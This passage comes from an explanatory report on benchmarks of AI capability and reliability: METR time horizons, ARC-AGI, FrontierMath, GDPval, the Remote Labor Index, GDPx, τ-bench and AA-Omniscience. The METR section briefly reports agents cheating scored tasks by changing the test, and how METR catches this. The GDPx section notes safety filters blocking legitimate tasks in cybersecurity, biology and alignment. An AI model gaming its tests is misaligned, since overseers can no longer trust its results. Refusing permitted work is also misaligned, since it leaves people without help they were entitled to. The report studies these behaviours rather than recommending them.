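By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini's to about one in 540. The experiment contradicts LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate, because a model's mistakes can make further mistakes more likely, but reasoning removed that effect in the models tested.

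Adding numbers is an easy kind of long task, though. A model can add them in any order and combine partial sums, whereas someone repairing software must often see the result of one change before choosing the next. Real work also offers many possible actions at each step. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one of an agent shopping on a simulated website. They treat their results as observations about current models, which further training might change, rather than as a property of transformers.

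### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures long tasks by how long they take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. An AI agent (a model in a scaffold with tools) then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

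P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent works on them, which is usually much less.

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had reached 59 minutes. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. Changing the tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, so the figure for any single model is much less certain than the direction of the trend.

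Long tasks are the hardest to measure, because writing them and paying people to complete them is expensive. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cheating adds to the problem, because a program scores each run and an agent may find a way to pass without doing the work, for example by changing the test. METR looks for such runs with keyword searches, language models and human reviewers, and changes their scores where necessary. Because the set has few long tasks, decisions about a handful of runs can noticeably change a leading model's horizon.

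It is also unclear whether equal multiples of human time mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons before Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have come from crossing this easier range.

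METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a day's work in any job. The people METR hires have no background knowledge of the project, so they are more like new freelancers than experienced staff, who would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

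### Ord's half-life and Claude Opus 4.5

Many uses need much better than even odds. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one success rate to another. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time, and that any failure ruins the whole task. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

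P = 0.5^(t/T)

T is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio for such noisy data.

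Ord's formula fits Claude Opus 4.5 poorly. On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, it predicts a success rate of 94% rather than 80%.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate after a reanalysis of METR's data, which fitted a Weibull curve, P = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). Here P is the probability of success on a task of length t, λ sets the timescale, and k describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The fitted k was about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people, so people's success falls off more slowly on very long tasks.

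Even with k at 0.6, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 should be about 44 minutes. Matching METR's two figures would require a k of about 0.48, but the fit gave Opus 4.5 a value similar to other models'. This puzzled Ord, who suggested that the data for any one model may be too noisy. He also noted that the Weibull curve gives 99% horizons one-twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, though both curves fit the data about equally well. A company that needs 99% reliability therefore can't tell from METR's headline figure which tasks it can safely hand over.

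Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a preprint that relied heavily on AI assistants for its mathematics, shows that METR's curve can't establish that an agent which gets through the start of a task has understood it and is likely to finish. Differences between tasks can produce the same curve, with a failure rate that falls over time. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Across all the tasks, 27% of attempts fail in the first hour, 20% of the remaining attempts fail in the second, and 14% of those still left fail in the third. The overall failure rate falls, even though the rate on each task is constant, because a growing share of the surviving attempts are at the easier tasks.

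According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The Opus 4.5 mismatch therefore most likely means that human time is a rough measure of how hard a task is for a model, and that a good model still fails on some fairly short tasks. Retrying won't help much with a task the model always fails, but a user who can tell which tasks it always completes could rely on it for those.

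Zhao tried to separate the two explanations using repeated attempts. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, a model should be about as likely to complete the task twice as to complete a single task twice as long. For leading models, two successes were typically as likely as one success on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This could mean that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded, or equally that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. In METR's newer data, the result disappears when the analysis is limited to tasks that people were actually timed on. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

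### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new results METR published on 20 November 2026. The tests include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

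One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produced much of the recent progress. Models could still be improving at judgement from a lower level, so the pattern doesn't show that judgement is out of reach. The rate of any improvement can't be measured from a single round of tests.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the length of tasks AI can complete in real work is growing more slowly than METR's trend suggests. He compares extrapolations of that trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

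A shorter horizon on real work would not by itself contradict METR, which has found similar exponential trends in several fields whose horizons differ greatly in length. If the horizon on real work were an eighth as long but also doubled every 131 days, it would lag by three doublings, or about 13 months. But if it is growing more slowly, as Naam's four months of data suggest, the lag will keep getting longer.

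## Tests of unfamiliar problems and of learning on the job

METR's time horizons mostly measure skills that developers heavily train their models in, such as programming. People at work also face problems that nobody trained them for, and they get better at these with practice. Puzzle benchmarks test how a system handles unfamiliar problems over a few minutes. Far fewer tests measure whether a system improves over weeks or months.

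### Having a skill and acquiring one

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. Developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or training it on enough examples. A chess program can beat the world champion and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two people with the same background reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after a thousand, the faster learner is more intelligent in this sense.

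The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. A system that needed vast amounts of training for each occupation might still outperform people at most paid work. It would then meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but not the foundation's.

### What a solver has to do

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in closed shapes and leave open ones empty. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, people take about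 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small computer games that have no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. It has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The score for each completed level is

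S = (h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. The score can go slightly above 100% if the AI needs fewer actions than the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. ARC Prize stops a run on a level after five times as many actions as the baseline, so a system could finish every level just inside the limit and score only about 4%. Later levels count for more.

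The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. ARC Prize excluded games that didn't meet this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, cites a study by LeGris and colleagues in which the average participant solved about 64% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in the older ARC-AGI-1.

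### From 20% to saturation

It took about five years for an AI system to score well on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answer immediately still do badly, however large they are. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly adjusts a model's weights using each puzzle's own examples. Late that year OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5%, according to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

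*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition. A year later, the AI researcher Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI without internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Three other teams also passed 85%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster still. ARC Prize now reports them for two harnesses, its term for the scaffold around a model. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter uses the context-management features that each model's developer built. The December figures in the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a small technology outlet's report on ARC Prize's results.

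| Model | Results from | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

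Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. The like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### One model, two scores

The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only its visible reply. It also drops the oldest messages once the record exceeds 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell about 42 frames would fill the record. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning, and when the record gets too long it replaces older material with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

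OpenAI tested the two features on GPT-5.6 Sol using the 25 public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again on each turn. The weights were the same in both tests, so part of what had looked like an inability to learn came from the harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort. With private reasoning off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. On the standard harness, it did better with reasoning off (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%). This may be because a model that can't think privately puts more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

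ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed on the standard harness, because it supplies all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down. But the human testers, who had no notepads, could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. The adapter is therefore closer to the conditions people played under, so its result is better evidence of whether the system can learn an unfamiliar game, though the standard harness is better for comparing companies' models.

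Some scaffolds contain so much human help that their scores mean little. Researchers hired by ARC Prize built one around three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another with or without the scaffold. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's software, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product.

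With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. The replays show that on the standard harness, the model kept track of a game by writing notes in a compact code of its own, with coordinates, rules and planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run programs in a separate test, it built a maze solver for one game and then added a model of the guards' patrols.

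### Whether practice on similar puzzles spoils the test

A developer can have a model invent new ARC puzzles and attempt them, check the answers with a program, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. The private test puzzles will then be familiar to the model even if nobody has leaked them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened to the first two ARC tests, whether or not developers intended it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

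For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games harder than the 25 public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. To test for novelty, it checked whether one program that solved two games could be less than half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. These measures make it harder to train for the private games, but a company could still generate thousands of games that follow the same design principles and train on them. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise in scores comes from such training.

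The action count also leaves out everything a model learned before the game began. A leading model is trained on far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, so GPT-6 Astra may learn more efficiently than people within a game but much less efficiently overall. Overall efficiency matters for Chollet's definition, but less to an employer, who doesn't pay for pretraining again with each new task.

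ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. It says the games have fixed rules and closed goals and lack the complexity of the real world. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* made a similar objection to o3's result. It argued that ARC puzzles suit a system that can try many combinations of known operations, whereas people often can't test a solution before they act. A manager reorganising a department, for example, gets one attempt and may not know for a year whether it worked.

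### New mathematics

Mathematics provides another kind of unfamiliar problem. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark has problems whose answers a program can check, and the hardest, in Tier 4, are research-level. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch later corrected many faulty problems across the benchmark and reduced Tier 4 to 43. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, equivalent to 42 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But the people who wrote these problems already knew the answers.

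Open problems are a stricter test of novelty, but it can be hard to establish that a problem is open. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems on the list. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published papers he hadn't known about. The literature search was useful, but the solutions weren't new. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for Erdős problem 728. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it.

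OpenAI has since claimed much larger results. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s about networks of points and lines. The conjecture states that if removing any one line never splits a network into more pieces, the network has a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, presenting them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that results without one could contain errors.

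Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem and that nobody had already solved the problem. The manuscripts without Lean proofs need experts to check every step. AI may reduce that backlog. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that 1,000 copies of Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to convert an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. The conversion required no new mathematics, but checking hundreds of manuscripts would take the same kind of work.

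### Do new proofs refute the claim that models only recombine?

One correct proof by a model of a previously unsolved problem refutes the claim that models can only repeat what is in their training text. Most such proofs by models probably combine known techniques in a new order, but so do most proofs by people. To show a limit on AI, someone defending the claim would have to identify something that mathematicians do and models don't.

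One candidate is inventing the concepts and questions that start a new field. People stated the cycle double cover conjecture and Erdős's problems, so a model that answers them hasn't shown that it could have thought of them. *ARC-AGI-3* says that efficient adaptation leading to such innovation is still well beyond machines, because reasoning models work best where they already have plenty of knowledge and a program can check their answers. Mathematics meets both conditions. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where people have already worked out rigorous abstractions.

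Evidence from biology gives this view some support. In tests where experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, the model reviewed literature and analysed data well but overestimated how novel a minor variation on existing work was, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mathematicians can use Lean to check a proof, but biologists have no program that can judge whether an idea is new and worth pursuing. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that current methods can find new results in a field where those results can be checked, but much weaker evidence about fields where the hard part is judging the result. ARC Prize plans to test this more directly with ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, which will require solvers to create new ideas.

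### Frozen weights and their substitutes

A model's weights don't change while it plays an ARC game, so it loses what it learned when the session ends unless a scaffold saves it. Companies could keep training a model on its daily work, but training on new material tends to damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Training a network on a new task can make it worse at an earlier one. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and answers question A with a + b and question B with b. After training on A, both weights are 1, which gives the correct answer of 2. The correct answer to B is 3, so training on B alone raises b to 3, and the network now answers A with 4. The weights a = −1 and b = 3 would answer both questions correctly, but training on B never changes a, because a has no effect on the answer to B. Mixing examples of A into the training on B would fix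 the problem. For a large model, developers would have to keep retraining it on a representative sample of everything it can do.

Lin and colleagues measured how much a language model forgets when it learns new facts in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After ordinary training on the new facts, the model's score on a set of older factual questions fell by 89%. The score fell by 71% when they trained only a small set of added weights, and by 11% with a design that updates a few slots in a large memory. Other researchers are designing architectures specifically for continual learning.

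Changing the training method can also help a model keep earlier skills as it learns new ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues used one model as both a teacher, with a worked example in its input, and a student, without one. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the model produces its own training text, the text stays close to what the model already does, so the updates disturb its existing skills less. The model learned several skills one after another without losing the earlier ones. However, this was a laboratory test of a few skills with worked examples supplied, which is still far from years of varied work without them.

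Notes and long contexts avoid forgetting because they don't change the model's weights. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that this can work very well for short games, most of which a person can finish in a few minutes. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the 2026 ARC Prize for best paper, went further and gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code. A searchable history suits facts and explicit rules, but it is less clear that it suits skills people find hard to put into words, such as judging when a client is about to lose patience.

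### A score of zero for long-term memory

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, weighted them equally, and scored two OpenAI models on tasks like those psychologists use to test people.

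| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

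Both models scored zero on storage, the ability to keep new information from earlier sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and document search "capability contortions" that hide this gap, because the model has to process the material again each time instead of having learned it.

The total can mislead because the equal weights are a choice. A model with full marks everywhere else and no long-term storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, yet it would start each day without anything it had learned on the job before. The profile also predates the models of 2026, which have probably improved on several rows. A user may not care whether a system remembers through its weights or its files if it gives the right answer next month. The zero for long-term storage therefore describes only the model, and it would take tests of whole systems over long periods to show how much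 it limits them.

### Patel's argument about workers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that this gap explains why companies hadn't replaced more office workers with AI. He said people are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise. He had spent many hours trying to use language models for his own work, such as editing transcripts and choosing clips. They did these jobs moderately well on the first attempt but didn't improve with feedback as a human assistant would.

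Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each attempt, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play well straight away. He argues that nobody would learn this way, however good the notes were. He accepts that models learn within a session, but says they lose much of what they pick up when the software summarises a long conversation.

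One reply is that a model can learn enough within its context. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in a 2026 interview that learning on the job might not be a barrier, because broad training already covers much of what a worker would learn and a context of a million tokens holds days or weeks of human reading. The ARC-AGI-3 results support him on short tasks. They also weaken Patel's complaint about summaries, because GPT-5.6 Sol did better with compaction than when the harness dropped old messages. But an employee's knowledge of a firm may not fit in a few lines of notes the way a game's rules do.

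Another reply is that the weights don't have to change during the job. An AI developer can collect its models' successes and failures and use them to train the next version, so that every user benefits. This works for problems that many customers share, but it helps little with one firm's unusual filing system or one editor's taste. Firms also may not want a supplier to train a shared model on their private records. Training separate weights for each firm would avoid that, but someone would have to pay for it and make sure that it didn't damage the model's other skills.

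Patel's argument also implies that a solution could have sudden effects. A person who learns a job can pass on only part of that knowledge, and only slowly. If copies of one model worked in thousands of firms and could merge what they learned, the model could gain experience of many occupations at once.

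## Reliability on paid work

Patel judged language models by trying them on his own work. Later in 2025, two groups of researchers built larger tests from work that employers or clients had already paid for, and a third test followed in November 2026. Scores on the three tests differ widely, partly because the tests use different standards for success. A good average score doesn't show whether a system that does a job well once will do it well again.

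### Three tests of paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 computer-based occupations, chosen because they account for the most pay in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned examples of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

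For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the professional and a model. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI now also has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on it.

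Experts who compared the same two pieces of work agreed only 71% of the time, so a GDPval score partly reflects the graders' taste. Some graders may also have recognised a model by its style, and Grok's output occasionally included its name. A larger limitation is that each request contains all the necessary context, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context, models did worse. GDPval also excludes physical work and any task that depends on unwritten knowledge, private personal data, proprietary software or talking to people.

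*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The researchers bought these completed projects from freelancers, mostly through Upwork. The work had taken the freelancers 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5. Human evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six. The result dates from October 2025, before any 2026 models were released, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

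The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail nearly all of them. The index excludes physical work, projects that require contact with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser. Leaving it out may have lowered the score, since programming is one of the things models do best.

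The research firm SemiAnalysis launched the GDPx benchmark on 1 November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's 206 tasks come from 14 specialist suppliers and cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, quantitative trading and biology. The firm chose fields where it expects the strongest models to be most valuable, and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, with 12%, and by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%.

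Tasks in law and finance normally earn no credit unless the whole answer passes. Safety filters also lower some models' scores by blocking tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, so Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that excludes those three fields and gives partial credit. They consider the test's difficulty its main strength because a hard test can still separate the next generation of models. A score of 19.3% therefore does not estimate how much of the paid work in the tested fields AI can do.

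### Why near-parity and near-zero can both be right

Much of the gap between 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index comes from the choice of work. The average freelance project in the Index took about four times as long as the average GDPval task, and many projects called for 3D models, animation, audio or video. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on activities many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, which models already did well. Better models don't explain the gap, because the two benchmarks appeared within weeks of each other.

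The two tests also define success differently. A grader comparing two reports can prefer the model's even if one of its figures is wrong, because the professional's may have worse faults, but a client would send the model's report back. A document that loses the comparison might still be good enough to use.

Errors also compound across the parts of a project, as they do across the steps of a long task. A client can't do much with an animated advertisement if three of its ten scenes are broken. If an agent had an independent 70% chance of doing each of ten parts acceptably, it would do all ten acceptably only 2.8% of the time.

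An unreliable system can still save time if someone checks its work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider the case where an expert reviews the model's output and does the task themselves if it isn't good enough. If the review takes r hours and the task takes the expert H hours, one attempt by the model saves time on average when its chance of success is above r/H. For a one-hour review of a seven-hour task, that threshold is about 14%. A model that succeeds 47.6% of the time would reduce the expert's average time to 4.7 hours, while one that succeeds 2.5% of the time would raise it to 7.8. This assumes that the reviewer notices bad work, which is harder when the work looks professional.

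### Succeeding every time

To do without the reviewer, a company needs a system that succeeds almost every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. But an average of 90% could also come from an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. That agent would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of tasks, and its user could learn which ones to give it. METR's results for GPT-5 were a mixture of these two patterns.

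τ-bench, a customer-service test from 2024, measures this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. (The similar-looking pass@k requires only one success.) An agent talks to a simulated customer and acts on a database, for example by changing a booking or issuing a refund. For an agent with a 90% chance on every attempt, pass@8 is over 99.99% while pass^8 is 43%. The lower figure is the one that matters to an airline, which can't wrongly refuse seven refunds on the way to granting the right one.

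Some newer results are much better. On the telecom part of τ-bench's successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 98.7%, according to The Decoder. If every ticket carried the same independent risk of failure, the model would handle eight in a row correctly 90% of the time and 100 in a row 27% of the time. Results are lower on harder analytical work. AA-AnalystAgent tests models on questions that use real spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If attempts at each question are independent, its average accuracy on a single attempt is between 62.5% and 91%.

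### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

A group at Princeton examined this question for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They ran each task five times, and then tried reworded instructions, tool failures and changes to data formats. They also asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. One of their measures is

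C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. If a customer is entitled to a refund and the agent grants it in three of five attempts, the task scores 0.04.

Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but the group's overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. But they were not much more consistent from one run to the next, and on GAIA they were no better than older models at telling which of their answers were wrong. They handled tool failures well, though rewording an instruction could still change the result.

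By these measures, reliability has lagged behind accuracy, but the consistency score can mislead because a model that always fails a task gets a perfect score. If an old model always fails a task and a new one succeeds four times in five, the score falls from 1 to 0.36, even though the chance of eight successes in a row rises from zero to 17%. This may partly explain why small models often seemed at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately from capability, but a customer would prefer the new model.

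The trend over time may also slightly understate newer models' reliability. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among likely tokens, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their normal randomness, though they were still generally more reliable than other models. The sample is also small, because 24 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline section had errors and the researchers used only the other 26. They compared models only with each other, so their results don't show how consistent a human customer-service agent would be.

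### How often models state falsehoods

Reliability also depends on whether a system admits that it doesn't know something. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures this with 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave the models no tools and told them that declining to answer was better than being wrong. The score is

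Index = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

Scores range from −100, for a model that gets everything wrong, to 100, for one that gets everything right. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, or no answers at all. This is the kind of scoring Kalai and colleagues recommended, with the confidence threshold set at 50%.

Only three of 36 models scored above zero in November 2025, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have ranked fourth. The wrong-answer column below and every index except Claude 4.1 Opus's are calculated from the rounded rates that Jackson and colleagues published.

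| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | About 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partly correct one or none. GPT-5's 81% is therefore a share of the questions it didn't get right, not of all its answers. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 guessed more often on the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered less than half as many correctly as either, but scored higher than GPT-5 because it declined more questions.

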